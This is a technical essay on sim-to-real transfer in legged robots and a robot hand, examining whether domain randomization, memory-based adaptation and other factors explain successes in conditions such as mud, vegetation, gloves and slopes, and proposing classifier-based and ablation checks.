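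**The glove** changes friction and shape, and training varied both, through the friction of the hand and the size and position of its parts. Training also varied the stiffness of the joints and the softness of contacts. The real fingertips already had rubber on them, so the glove may have changed the grip less there than on the rest of the hand. If the glove doubled the friction, the new value would still fall within a training range of typical width.

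However, a glove changes all these quantities together, and ADR draws each of them independently. If a match required five quantities to fall in the top tenth of their ranges, only one episode in 100,000 would qualify. But the cube policy had about 13,000 years of simulated practice. Even if every episode had lasted for 50 goals at the longest time limit of 128 seconds each, that would make about 64 million episodes, and about 640 of them would match. The real number of matches might be smaller, because the ranges were narrower for much of that time. Whether training covered a condition therefore depends on how much the policy practised as well as how wide its ranges were.

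The blanket is different because it mainly affects what the cameras record. The policy gets the cube's position and orientation from a separate network that interprets images from three cameras. OpenAI trained that network on rendered images with varied camera angles, lighting, colours, materials and image noise, but the listed variations include no object between the camera and the cube. The network did have to cope with the hand's fingers and palm, which often hide part of the cube, and the policy trained with noisy position readings, so it could tolerate small errors from the cameras. Neither kind of training prepares the system for losing sight of the cube completely.

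How remarkable the result is therefore depends on how much of the cube the blanket hid, and for how long. It also depends on which cube was used. The modified cube had sensors that sent its face angles by radio, which a blanket does not block, so the robot would still have received those angles even if the cube had been completely hidden.

Of these disturbances, the blanket least resembles anything in training, so a count of successes under the blanket would have been the best evidence that the system copes with something new.

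How severe a condition seems is a poor guide to whether the training covered it. OpenAI's older block policy lost most of its performance after small changes to the hand that sound milder than putting a glove on it.

### Vegetation, mud and a payload on the ANYmal

Lee and colleagues chose simulated terrains that would present representative challenges "such as foot slippage and foot-trapping". Their hills had bumps of up to 5 cm, and one version was slippery, with an average friction coefficient of 0.3 instead of 0.7. Another terrain consisted of square blocks, 10 to 50 cm wide and of random height up to 30 cm, which caught the robot's feet. The researchers also applied random forces to the robot's body and added noise to its sensor readings.

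A foot that hits a root or a branch stops in mid-swing, as it does against the side of a block. The simulated robot's shins and thighs could also hit the terrain, so a collision above the foot was not new either. Grass and bushes, by contrast, bend and slow the leg gradually. They may also hold several legs at once and drag on the body. The random forces applied to the body in simulation are the closest match for that drag.

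The researchers have some evidence that the policy treated vegetation this way. After training, they fitted a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct the simulator's hidden quantities from the policy's internal signals. When the real robot pushed through dense vegetation, the decoder output a force on the body opposite to the direction of travel. With the 10 kg payload, it output a downward force. On the wet whiteboard, the friction estimate fell as soon as the first foot slipped. It rose again about two seconds after the robot reached normal ground, and the policy's memory is also two seconds long.

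This supports the coverage account, but less strongly than it seems. The decoder can only output the quantities it learned to reconstruct, such as friction, ground height, contact and external force. It has no output for "twigs", so it would express any condition in simulated terms, even one that resembled nothing in training. The decoder also outputs a margin of uncertainty, which was notably large for ground height in natural terrain. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy had detected the roughness, but unfamiliar histories might also widen the margin.

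The training covered some effects of mud better than others. The slippery hills cover sliding. A foot that sinks 4 cm ends up where it would have been if it had stepped into a dip in the rough simulated ground, although the dip stops it abruptly and mud slows it down. Suction has no direct counterpart, because rigid ground can push a foot up and resist its sliding but cannot hold it down when the leg lifts. When a foot is trapped against a block, the leg also moves less than the policy commanded, but the force on the foot points backwards instead of down. Suction is therefore the effect that most deserves a separate test.

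A payload is easier to compare because its main effect is its weight. Ten kilograms press down on the robot with 98 newtons, and a random downward force of the same size would bend the legs equally. The effects differ when the body accelerates. If the robot's back accelerates upwards at 2 m/s², the payload adds another 20 newtons, while a constant force adds none. This difference is small at the modest speeds at which the ANYmal walked, so the training may well have covered the payload if its random forces were large enough. For comparison, the researchers used a sideways force of 50 newtons when they tested robustness in simulation.

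### The A1's ranges

Kumar and colleagues published every range they varied, along with the slightly wider ranges they used for simulated tests.

| Quantity | Training range | Range in simulated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.05 to 4.5 | 0.04 to 6.0 |
| Joint stiffness setting ($K_p$) | 50 to 60 | 45 to 65 |
| Joint damping setting ($K_d$) | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Payload (kg) | 0 to 6 | 0 to 7 |
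| Shift of the centre of mass (printed as cm) | −0.15 to 0.15 | −0.18 to 0.18 |
| Motor strength (1 = nominal) | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.88 to 1.22 |
| Chance of a new draw at each time step | 0.004 | 0.01 |

The unit given for the shift in the centre of mass may be a misprint. A shift of 0.15 cm (1.5 mm) would hardly disturb a 12 kg robot, while 0.15 m would be a severe test. Readers need to know which unit is correct to judge whether training covered an unbalanced load.

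The last row gives a 0.004 chance per step that the physical parameters change. The robot takes 100 steps per second, so they changed every 2.5 seconds on average, while it was walking. In one real test, the researchers threw a 5 kg sandbag onto the robot's back mid-run. The load was within the training range, and loads had changed mid-run throughout training, so only the impact of the landing was new. The oily plastic sheet was probably covered too, since training included friction as low as 0.05 and sudden changes in friction.

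The 12 kg payload is twice the heaviest in training, but part of the excess was covered under other names. The motors act somewhat like springs. To hold up a weight $W$, a joint sags away from its commanded position until the motor produces enough torque, and the sag is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{W}{s\,K_p}$$

where $s$ is the motor strength and $K_p$ the stiffness setting, which was 55 on the real robot. With a 6 kg load, motors at 0.9 strength and a stiffness of 50, a simulated robot reached $18/(0.9\times50)=0.40$. The real robot reaches the same value with a 10 kg load, since $22/55=0.40$. A 12 kg load gives 0.44, about 9% more than the worst simulated case.

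That worst case may have been very rare. The simulator tracks a separate strength for each of the 12 motors, and if it draws them independently, they are hardly ever all weak at once. With average motors, the simulated sag goes up to 0.36. The real robot reaches that sag at about 8 kg, and its sag at 12 kg is 21% greater. This estimate ignores the payload's inertia and the limits of the motors, but it suggests that the policy extrapolated by roughly a tenth to a fifth, whereas the payload column alone implies a factor of two.

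The A1's training, by contrast, covers vegetation less well than the ANYmal's. The A1's table contains no random pushes, because Kumar and colleagues relied on uneven ground to make the robot robust. The only counterparts in its training to tall grass pulling on the legs are feet hitting bumps and perhaps weak motors. The A1's perfect record in tall vegetation would therefore be more surprising than the ANYmal's, but the number of trials behind it is unknown.

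### Is coverage by accident a success?

Defenders of randomization can accept all these matches and reply that they are the purpose of the method. Lee and colleagues describe it as a way to make a controller robust to a range of conditions that covers the real ones, without anyone having to model those precisely. Kumar and colleagues also wanted training to "encompass what the robot will encounter in the real world", yet they stress on the first page of their paper that the robot had never seen sinking ground, obstructive vegetation or stairs. Both statements can be true if training covered the effects of these terrains without simulating the materials themselves.

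On this view, getting a robot through a bush without the enormous effort of simulating plants is a practical achievement, whatever the explanation. Someone who needs a robot for a forest has little reason to care whether the policy generalized or had trained on something equivalent.

Whether success comes from coverage or from a more general ability matters for predicting how the robot will handle the next condition. If it comes from coverage, the policy should cope with new causes of familiar effects but fail when the effect itself is new, so a robot trained on slipping and tripping should handle wet leaves better than suction. If training produced a more general ability, suction should not be a special problem. Successes in covered conditions support only the claim that the robot copes with slips and trips whatever causes them, not the larger claim that it copes with things nobody thought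 of.

The coverage check also affects how much weight a reader should give each report. A walk across stones is stronger evidence of robustness to unsimulated conditions for the policy of Spoljaric and colleagues, which trained on flat floors, than for the ANYmal's, which trained on rough ground. For the locked knee that Liu and colleagues demonstrated in 2025, a reader would need to check the computer-generated bodies used in training. If some of them had a leg that could barely bend, the training partly covered the locked knee.

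### Measuring the resemblance

A serious objection to all of these comparisons is that anyone can find a resemblance once the result is known. The ANYmal walked through mud, and we can attribute that to the slippery hills in its simulated training. If it had got stuck, we could have attributed that to the lack of anything like suction in the same appendix. An explanation that fits either outcome can't predict which will happen. Recording the closest simulated draw, and the success rate in it, before the robot enters the mud partly solves this problem, but it would be better to measure the gap between the simulated conditions and the mud.

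A classifier can do this. An engineer records histories from the real robot in the mud, generates histories from a simulated draw with the same policy and steering commands, and trains a network to tell the two apart. If there are equally many of each, and $A$ is the set of histories that the network labels "real", then:

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\,Q_c(A)+\tfrac12\bigl(1-P_\mu(A)\bigr)\le\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,d(Q_c,P_\mu)$$

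An accuracy of 80% on histories the network has not trained on shows that the distance is at least 0.6, apart from sampling error. An accuracy near 50% means either that the histories are alike or that the network is too weak to find the difference. The engineer can settle this by testing whether the same network can separate two simulated draws that are known to differ.

The engineer has to compare the real recordings with the single training draw that matches them best, because comparing them with the whole training range gives a misleading answer. Suppose training used 100 equally likely and clearly different floors, and the real floor is exactly one of them. The real histories then match only 1% of the pool, so a classifier can usually tell them from the pool and the distance is 0.99, even though training covered the floor perfectly. To find the best match, the engineer searches for the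 draw that is hardest for the classifier to separate from the real recordings, then repeats the comparison on fresh recordings, since a search over many draws will turn up some matches by luck.

Neighbouring half-second windows from one walk are almost identical, so the engineer must train and test the classifier on different walks. The classifier may also pick up differences unrelated to mud, such as the electrical noise of a real sensor, so the engineer must run the same comparison for the real robot on an ordinary laboratory floor. If the classifier reaches 90% accuracy on the floor and 91% in the mud, the mud has added almost nothing to the gap between simulation and reality that the policy already handles. If the figures are 60% and 95%, the mud has added a great deal to that gap.

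Akkaya and colleagues mention that Chebotar and colleagues (2018) used a measure of discrepancy with real recordings to guide the choice of simulations, and that another group used a discriminator, a classifier of this type, for a similar purpose. Both groups used the comparison to improve training, but the same tools can test a claim about an unsimulated condition after training. The 2025 method of Fickinger and colleagues, which fits the ranges of the simulator to real recordings, could also be used for this. If the best fit to recordings from mud falls well inside the original ranges and reproduces the recordings closely, the training covered the mud.

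None of the teams behind the ANYmal, the A1 and the robot hand reported such a measurement for their unsimulated conditions. As of 2026, an engineer can make an approximate version of it without a robot. Kamohara and colleagues have built a training simulator with ground that gives way, so the engineer can run a policy trained on rigid ground in it and compare the histories with those from rigid draws. If both simulators use the same model of the robot and its sensors, the classifier can't tell the histories apart by sensor noise, and any remaining difference comes from the ground. The result is only as good as the model of the soft ground, but it can identify a condition worth testing on a real robot.

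## Checking whether the policy adapts while it runs

A policy's network weights are fixed after training, but a policy with memory can still change its behaviour during a run by inferring the friction or load from its recent sensor readings and commands. Kumar and colleagues explain the A1's results this way, and Akkaya and colleagues do the same for the robot hand. If they are right, a robot can cross mud without having trained on it, because it infers how the ground behaves as it walks.

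A policy that adapts while it runs learned to do so in the simulator, where it trained only on variations the simulator could produce. A reader therefore has to check whether the robot adapted at all and, if it did, whether it adapted to something that varied in training or to an effect the simulator lacked.

### From half a second of history to eight numbers

Kumar and colleagues trained the A1's system, RMA, in two stages. In the first, the simulator gives a small network, the encoder, 17 numbers that the real robot does not measure: the load and its position (three numbers), the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the height of the ground. The encoder compresses them into eight numbers and passes these to the walking policy. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the eight numbers come to encode whatever helps the robot walk, and no single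 one has to represent friction or weight.

In the second stage, the researchers trained the adaptation module to estimate the eight numbers from the last 50 readings and commands. The simulator can compute the right answer at every step, so the module learns from examples by minimizing the squared error:

$$\lVert \hat z_t - z_t\rVert^2,\qquad \hat z_t=\phi(x_{t-50},a_{t-50},\ldots,x_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

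Here $x$ stands for the readings, $a$ for the commands, $z_t$ for the encoder's eight numbers, $\phi$ for the module and $\hat z_t$ for its estimate.

The estimate is possible because the joints miss their commanded positions by an amount that depends on the conditions. A heavier load makes the legs sag further, as in the payload calculation. On a slippery floor, the joints may move too far and too fast just after the foot lands.

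Kumar and colleagues let the module's own estimates guide the simulated robot while they collected the training data, as in the training of the ANYmal's student. They did this even at the start, when the estimates were still random. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second, and the policy issues 100 commands a second, using the latest estimate for each.

Kumar and colleagues published traces from two real runs, each showing only two of the eight numbers. On the oily sheet, the robot began to slip after about two seconds, and the first and fifth numbers shifted. The robot then recovered roughly its old stepping rhythm, with somewhat more torque in the knee, while the two numbers continued to reflect the slippery floor. In the other run, the second and seventh numbers jumped when a 5 kg sandbag landed on the robot's back. Kumar and colleagues don't explain why they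 plotted these numbers, and a reader can't tell what the other six did in each run. The traces show the module reacting on a real robot, but to changes in friction and load, which had both varied in training.

The module outputs eight numbers for any history, including one from a bog. Training tied those numbers only to conditions on rigid ground, so the response they lead to may not suit a foot stuck in mud.

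### What the adaptation module adds

Kumar and colleagues compared RMA with several alternatives in simulation. They trained three policies for each method and ran each policy for 1,000 episodes. The physical parameters changed about once a second, within ranges slightly wider than those used in training.

| Method | What it uses during the run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | The true values from the simulator | 76.2% |
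| RMA | Eight numbers estimated from half a second of history | 73.5% |
| Robust policy | No description of the surroundings, in training or in the test | 62.4% |
| System identification | Estimates of the physical parameters themselves | 56.5% |
| RMA with the module switched off | No description, although the policy trained with one | 52.1% |
| Offline tuning | Eight numbers adjusted by trial and error in the test conditions | 41.7% |

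RMA comes within three points of a policy that receives the true values, so half a second of history is nearly enough to handle these parameters. System identification does worse, which fits the researchers' argument that the policy needs information about how to respond rather than an estimate of the friction.

Switching the module off lowers performance by 21 points, but this exaggerates the value of adaptation because the walking policy learned to rely on an input that it no longer receives. The robust policy learned from the start to manage without that input, and RMA beats it by only 11 points. On the real robot, Kumar and colleagues compared RMA only with the version that had its module switched off. That version walked on a wooden floor without any tuning, but it did substantially worse than full RMA across the harder indoor tasks. They did not run the robust policy on the robot, so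 nobody knows how much of RMA's advantage would have remained against it.

In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues compared RMA with a robust policy trained on the same wide ranges. They tested both in simulation on the two-legged TRON1, which weighs about 19 kg, with a 15 kg load in one test and a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25 in the other. Both values were within the training ranges, which included loads up to 20 kg and friction coefficients down to 0.05. RMA completed 70% of the ten-second walking segments with the load and 95% on the slippery floor, while the robust policy completed none in either test.

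The robust policy scored zero because it walked in a deep crouch, on its knees. Although this kept the robot stable, the researchers counted it as failure because they wanted an upright gait. RMA's 70% is also uncertain, since the rate varied between the three training runs with a standard deviation of 26 points. An engineer who trains RMA once might get a much better or much worse controller.

Dai and colleagues also tried to estimate the slippery floor's friction explicitly by fitting the simulator's value to recorded motion. The fit gave 0.89 instead of 0.25, and a policy trained at 0.89 failed every segment. They never ran RMA on the real TRON1, so their RMA results come from simulation and concern parameters that training varied.

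### A foot that hits a step

Adaptation is easier to see in the ANYmal's response to a trapped foot. Lee and colleagues had the robot walk into a step 16.8 cm high. Its left front foot rises to at most 12.9 cm on flat ground, too low to clear the step, but after hitting it the foot rose as high as 22.5 cm and got over. The policy also responded when the obstacle struck the middle of the shin, a collision that a hand-written rule would miss if it waited for contact at the foot.

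To find out what the policy was using, the researchers calculated how strongly each past reading affected the commanded foot height. The collision happened about 2.1 seconds into the recording, and at 3.4 seconds the command still depended on the joint readings from the moment of impact. A half-second memory like the A1's would no longer contain those readings.

Lee and colleagues stress that nobody programmed this reflex, but the training made it likely. Blocks in the simulator trapped feet, and the reward included a bonus for lifting each swinging foot above the surrounding ground. The teacher policy received the height of that ground, so it could lift the foot in time. The student did not receive it and often had no evidence of a block until a foot hit it. By copying the teacher's commands then, the student could learn to lift the foot higher after a collision. The reflex is therefore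 a good example of inferring a hidden quantity from memory, but that quantity, the height of rigid ground, varied throughout training.

The researchers then measured how much memory length matters. They trained students with memories from 20 milliseconds to two seconds, five for each length, and gave them 100 simulated trials per test. The networks all had about 160,000 weights, so network size can't explain the differences.

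Memory length made little difference on smooth slopes. On steps, longer memory let the robot climb higher. Robots with short memories failed most often when their hind legs reached the step, possibly because the front legs' collision was no longer in memory. When a sideways force of 50 newtons pushed the robot for five seconds, it drifted 35.5% less with two seconds of memory than with 20 milliseconds.

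Readers can use these results as a rough check on a report. A policy whose memory covers only a fraction of a second can react to a slip or a sagging leg, but not to something that happened two steps earlier.

### Wiping the hand's memory

Akkaya and colleagues tested adaptation in the Rubik's cube policy entirely in simulation. They ran 10,000 trials in which the hand only had to flip the cube, up to 50 times, and recorded the time and failure rate for each flip. They interrupted the policy by changing something after the 10th flip and again after the 30th.

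Without interruptions, the first flip took longest. The time per flip then fell by about 1.6 seconds to roughly 4 seconds, and failures were most common early on. One would expect this pattern if the policy used the first flips to learn about the cube and the hand. However, each trial started with the cube in a random position, and a good grip from earlier flips would also make later ones faster.

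Interrupting a trial helps to separate the effect of missing information from that of the cube's starting position. In one test, Akkaya and colleagues erased the policy's hidden state, the numbers its recurrent network carries from step to step, and left the physics and the cube's position unchanged. The time per flip jumped and then came down again. Since only the memory had changed, the policy must have been using it to flip faster. The jump was much smaller than the initial delay, and the failure rate stayed close to zero, which the researchers attribute to the cube's good position in the hand. The slow start of a normal trial therefore reflects the starting position as well as missing information.

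In another version, they kept the memory and drew new values for all the randomized physical parameters. The time per flip rose and recovered much as it did after a memory wipe, but failures were more likely. The researchers attribute the extra failures to the policy still acting on its estimate of the old physics. An outdated estimate can thus be worse than none, which matters for a robot that steps from a road into a bog.

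Disabling a random joint gave less favourable results. The failure rate jumped and then declined gradually. If a joint was disabled from the beginning, the hand improved over all 50 flips but never matched an intact hand. If the joint failed during the trial, the hand never quite caught up even with the one that had started with the fault. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy may have settled on an estimate it could no longer revise, or may have had fewer flips to learn about the fault, but they did not test which is right. Training had also included somewhat similar faults, since the random network adversary had made joints respond poorly to commands.

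For the timing curves, the researchers used only trials that reached all 50 flips, however slowly, and excluded those in which the hand dropped the cube earlier. Otherwise, trials in difficult simulated worlds would disappear from the average as they failed, and the average time per flip would fall even if the policy learned nothing. Suppose a flip takes 3.5 seconds in half the worlds and 6 seconds in the other half, for an average of 4.75 seconds. If half of the difficult trials fail, the average over the remaining trials is 4.33 seconds, although the hand is no faster in any world.

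The same problem affects the failure curves, which include the trials that ended early. After a joint breaks, the hands that lost an essential joint fail first, and the rest fail less often whether or not they adapt. The gradual decline in failures is therefore weaker evidence of learning than the decline in time per flip. The jump in failures right after the break is reliable, because losing those hands early can only lower the curve.

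### Reading the cube's size from the hidden state

The interruptions show that the policy uses its memory, but they don't show what the memory contains. To find out, Akkaya and colleagues trained probes, small separate networks that receive the hidden state and predict whether a physical parameter is above or below its average. They tested each probe on simulated worlds it had not trained on.

At the start of a run, the probes did no better than guessing. As the hand handled the cube, their accuracy rose to over 80% for its size but stayed between 50% and 60%, barely above chance, for its mass. The researchers suggest that mass matters less because the policy turns the cube slowly and deliberately. Their older task supports this, because the policy there tossed a plain block around while turning it, and its hidden state contained more information about mass.

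A finer probe had to predict which of eight equal intervals contained the cube's size. Guessing leaves 3 bits of uncertainty, since $2^3=8$. Within five seconds the uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits, and it levelled off at about 2 bits, the same as choosing among four equally likely intervals. So the hidden state narrows the size to roughly half the training range, which is much less precise than a measurement but apparently enough to flip the cube.

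The probes' accuracy also rose with the breadth of the randomization. Akkaya and colleagues compared four policies for the block task, with typical randomization ranges from about 0.4 to 1.4 in the internal units of automatic domain randomization. After 4.8 seconds, the probes classified the block's size correctly in 68%, 75%, 79% and 83% of cases, from the narrowest training to the broadest. The researchers conclude that varied training teaches a policy to identify its surroundings.

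The trend is clear, but breadth of training may not be its only cause. The policies with broader training had also trained for longer, from 0.64 days for the narrowest to nearly 14 days for the third. The researchers don't state whether every probe was tested on the same range of block sizes. If each probe used its own policy's range, the broader ranges contained more extreme sizes, which are easier to tell apart.

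A probe also can't show that the policy uses the information the probe finds. A hidden state that only tracked the fingertips around the cube would also reveal the cube's size. The memory wipe partly addresses this by showing that the policy slows down when it loses the contents of its memory, but it doesn't show which contents mattered. Training had varied every quantity the probes tested for (size, mass, gravity and the length of a time step).

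### Memories that outlast a fall

In 2025, Liu and colleagues extended the memory much further. A six-layer network of the type they used can draw on up to about 18 seconds of history. They trained the policy to maximize its combined reward over several attempts with the same simulated robot, so an early fall could raise the total if it helped the policy find out how the robot moves.

They compared their policy with a network that received exact information about the robot's body but remembered only 64 time steps, about 1.3 seconds. Across ten simulated commercial robots, their policy scored 0.96 and the short-memory network scored 0.78. On the two-legged TRON1, the scores were 0.87 and 0.07. A long memory is not sufficient by itself, since the simple recurrent network scored only 0.37 in the same test even though its memory had no fixed limit.

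Liu and colleagues also doubled the randomization ranges and measured how long simulated robots stayed upright over six seconds, with 50,000 episodes per setting. All four types of robot stayed upright longer when the policy had more time to adapt beforehand. This is good evidence that the policy adapts beyond its training ranges, but the test used larger values of quantities that training already varied.

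They also tested real robots. They cut off the lower legs of a four-legged robot, giving it a body that training had not included. At first it only stepped in place. It then began to swing its thighs widely and moved forward, after seven or eight seconds according to the main text, or tens of seconds according to the caption. In another test, the policy had to balance a robot on two legs without ankle motors. The robot fell on the first attempt and walked steadily on the third.

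An improvement on the third attempt could also be luck, because a policy that succeeds one time in three will often succeed after two failures. Repeating the three attempts with the memory erased in between could rule this out, but Liu and colleagues don't report such a test on the real robot. Their simulated TRON1 results make luck less likely, since five seconds of practice raised the average score over 1,000 environments. The best sign in these reports of adaptation to a body unlike those in training is the robot with severed legs, which changed its gait within a single run and in a way that suited its new body, though the number of attempts isn't reported.

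### Sand and foam

Radosavovic and colleagues recorded the Digit humanoid on a hard trail and on sand, which its training did not include. The hip moved through the same positions on both surfaces, but with more torque on sand. Torque depends on the joint's actual position and on the commands and stiffness settings that the policy chooses. Since the positions were the same, the policy must have changed its commands or stiffness settings to produce the extra torque.

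The policy responded to sand on a real robot, but it did not necessarily identify sand as something new, because a leg that lags behind its command needs more torque whether sand, a slope or a heavy load holds it back. The researchers also found that the network's internal signals formed six separate clusters on six terrains. The signals therefore differed between the recordings, but two recordings on the same terrain might also have differed. Comparing separate walks on the same sand would show whether they do.

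The sand recording shows that the robot responded, but not that it needed memory to do so. Testing whether it did would require erasing or disabling a real robot's memory while it copes with a material its simulator lacked. Kumar and colleagues came closest when they ran the A1 on foam with and without the adaptation module, although the version without it was handicapped.

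## Checking whether randomization deserves the credit

When a robot walks through snow, its success is evidence about the whole system, including the motors, the feet and the rewards it trained on. Reports tend to credit randomized simulation, often together with the policy's memory, but several other parts could have produced the same success. Researchers can run an ablation to measure what one part contributed, retraining or rerunning the system without that part and testing both versions under the same conditions.

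### What else could keep the robot on its feet

Compliant joints are the simplest alternative. Most walking policies output a target angle for each joint, and a fixed rule converts it into a motor torque:

$$\tau=K_p\,(q^{\text{target}}-q)-K_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the joint's angle, $\dot q$ its speed, $K_p$ the stiffness and $K_d$ the damping. Suppose a root holds a leg joint 0.2 radians short of its target. The joint pushes with 4 newton-metres at a stiffness of 20 and 10 newton-metres at a stiffness of 50, the two fixed settings that Spoljaric and colleagues tried. The softer leg yields more to the root and disturbs the body less, even if the policy has learned nothing about roots. Akkaya and colleagues did something similar on the robot hand, tuning each motor's torque limit to be as low as possible while the fingers still reached their commanded positions.

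The ANYmal also has a built-in stepping pattern. Each leg has a clock that runs at 1.25 cycles per second unless the policy changes its speed. During half of each cycle, a formula raises the foot's target by as much as 20 cm and lowers it again. The policy only adds corrections, so with suitable timing between the legs, the robot could step in place without it. Lifting its feet that high will get the robot out of some snow even if it didn't learn how in training.

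The same robot's motors drive the legs through springs, which makes their response hard to calculate. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a network for each robot to reproduce that response from the joint's position error and speed at the current moment and 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier. A policy trained with realistic simulated motors has less to correct for on the real robot, so it has more margin on unfamiliar ground.

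Rewards can also help a robot withstand conditions it never met in simulation. Lee and colleagues penalized high torque and abrupt changes in the feet's targets. Smooth movement depends less on exact timing, so it should suffer less when the ground gives way late or unevenly.

Varied terrain shapes give a policy practice in stumbling and recovering, even if friction and mass never change. Some researchers count terrain among the randomized quantities and others don't, so when a report credits "randomization" for a robot's robustness, the cause may be the hills and steps it trained on.

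Some of the robustness may also come from the hardware. The rubber on the fingertips of OpenAI's hand improves its grip, and a heavy robot with strong motors can push through grass that would stop a light one.

Each candidate in the table needs its own comparison, which must test both versions with the same snow, mud or glove.

| Candidate | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Randomized physics | Same training, with every parameter fixed at its best estimate |
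| Compliant joints | Same training at low and high stiffness |
| Built-in stepping pattern | Same training, with the policy commanding the joints directly |
| Learned motor model | Same training with idealized motors |
| Rewards for smooth or low-energy motion | Same training without those terms |
| Varied terrain shapes | Same randomized physics on a flat floor |
| Sturdy hardware | A different controller on the same robot |

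Lee and colleagues ran an older controller on the same robots in the forest, where it kept falling, so sturdy hardware alone did not explain the new controller's success. Spoljaric and colleagues trained six versions of a policy with identical randomization but different ways of controlling stiffness, then compared them in simulation on speed tracking, energy use and recovery from pushes. For pushes below 300 newtons, success rates ranged from 81.64% to 90.44%. The two versions with fixed stiffness differed by only 1.3 points, although one was two and a half times as stiff as the other. The version with the highest rate set the stiffness of every joint separately, but it was the worst at keeping to the commanded speed. They also tested fixed and adjustable stiffness on the real robot with a 5 kg load, but they give no success rates for that test.

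Removing one part at a time can mislead when two parts do the same job. In an invented example, a robot with soft joints and randomized training crosses snow in 90% of attempts. With only one of the two, it succeeds in 85%, and with neither, in 20%. Removing either one lowers the success rate by only five points, although removing both lowers it by 70. To detect this, researchers have to test all four combinations.

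### Hand-set and automatic ranges on the real hand

Akkaya and colleagues compared randomization methods on OpenAI's robot hand, using the older task of turning a block to up to 50 target orientations in a row. They tested each policy in ten trials on the real hand and 500 in a simulator with manually set randomization ranges. The table below gives typical range widths in the internal units of automatic domain randomization (ADR).

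| Policy | Training time | Typical range width | Mean targets, simulated | Mean targets, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges | 13.78 days | at most 0.71 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, small | 0.64 days | 0.41 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, medium | 4.37 days | 0.87 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, large | 13.76 days | 1.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, XL | longer, no figure | 1.36 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, XXL | longer, no figure | 1.48 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

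The fair comparison is between the policy trained with manually set randomization and the large ADR policy, because both had the same network, training settings and training time. The ADR policy reached nearly five times as many targets on the real hand, but the manual policy did slightly better in simulation. Choosing between them by simulated score would have meant choosing the one that did worse on the real hand.

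The rest of the table is weaker evidence that breadth causes success. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of a single training run, and the two largest come from separate runs that trained for longer and with more computing power, so breadth and training increase together from row to row. The medium policy had wider ranges than the hand-set one but less than a third of its training, and the two did about equally well on the hand. Each comparison also uses only one trained policy of each kind, so the ten trials show how much that policy's results vary but not how much results would differ between policies trained the same way.

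Akkaya and colleagues attribute the failure of the policy with manually set ranges to not having retuned those ranges after changing the robot hand. Their older policy, with ranges tuned to the earlier hand, had averaged 18.8 targets, more than the large and XL versions of ADR. The result shows that ADR can replace months of tuning, but not that well-tuned narrow ranges always do worse.

Part of ADR's lead may come from widening the ranges gradually during training. The researchers took the ranges ADR had reached at four points and trained new policies from scratch on each set. In simulated tests, all of these policies learned more slowly than one whose ranges grew as it improved, and those trained on the widest ranges learned slowest.

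On the Rubik's cube, ADR had only a small advantage at equal training time. After about two weeks, the policy trained with hand-set ranges averaged 1.8 steps and the ADR policy 3.8, and neither got past eight of the 43 steps in any trial. The well-known results came from policies that trained for months while the engineers also changed the network, the simulator and the training settings. The two best policies trained on almost equally wide ranges but averaged 17.8 and 26.8 steps, so either luck over ten trials or something other than breadth accounts for that difference.

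A separate test on the same hand suggests that the simulator's accuracy deserves credit. Akkaya and colleagues modelled the tendons that link the finger joints and adjusted the simulator until its joints moved like the real ones. On a simplified cube, a policy trained in the improved simulator averaged 14.3 face rotations, against 4.8 for one trained in the old simulator, in ten real trials each. They report spreads of ±6.56 and ±2.89 respectively, without explaining what these measure. The spreads must be standard deviations, because ten counts with a mean of 4.8 and a median of 5 can't have a standard error as large as 2.89. The gap is therefore about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance variation in the trials.

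None of these control policies was compared with a version trained without randomization. Only the network that estimates the cube's position from camera images had such a comparison. Without randomized images, its average error in the cube's orientation was 3.95 degrees in simulation and 128.83 degrees on real images. Random guesses would be wrong by about 126.5 degrees on average, so the network did no better than chance on real images. With randomization, the real error fell to 7.81 degrees. This very large effect concerns what the cameras record, whereas a rubber glove mainly changes the physics.

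### Walking robots trained without randomization

Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, ran a control of this kind on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Their policies walked without cameras and were trained in a simple simulation. The first ones took about 11 minutes to train on a consumer graphics card.

The first test compared two policies that differed only in friction training. Both trained with randomized masses, part lengths and centre of mass, but one also trained with friction coefficients from 0.6 to 1.0, while the other always had 1.0. Each policy then walked ten times over a wet vinyl sheet, in alternating trials so that changes in the sheet would affect both. The robot fell in three trials with the fixed-friction policy and in none with the other. If randomizing friction made no difference, three falls in 20 trials would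 all occur with the fixed-friction policy about 10% of the time, so this result is weak evidence by itself that randomizing friction helped. On carpet the two policies performed almost identically.

The second test took place in an indoor facility that imitates the moon's surface. The researchers compared a policy without randomization, the policy with randomized friction, and a new one that was also trained on slopes. The new policy's training started on flat ground and added slopes of up to 20 degrees in stages. All three performed about equally well on the facility's flat ground.

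They differed when the robot had to walk forward across the side of a slope, again in ten trials each:

- Without randomization, the robot fell in nine trials, within a couple of seconds of stepping onto the slope.
- With randomized friction and body properties, it fell in some trials and crossed in others. Naik and colleagues don't give the count.
- With slope training, it either crossed or stopped partway and stood still on the slope.

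The middle result bears most directly on unsimulated conditions. That policy had walked only on flat ground, and varying other properties seems to have helped it on a slope, though Naik and colleagues say cautiously that it generalized "slightly". Its training differed from the unrandomized policy's in friction, masses, part lengths and centre of mass, so any of these may have produced the improvement. A shifted centre of mass puts extra weight on the legs of one side, much as a side slope does, so training may have partly covered the slope's effect.

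The third policy had practised on slopes, so its results are not evidence about unsimulated conditions. It also had 350 million training steps, 100 million more than the friction policy. It tended to stop, which makes it unclear what counts as success, since a robot that stops halfway has neither fallen nor arrived. Naik and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to stop because falling was penalized.

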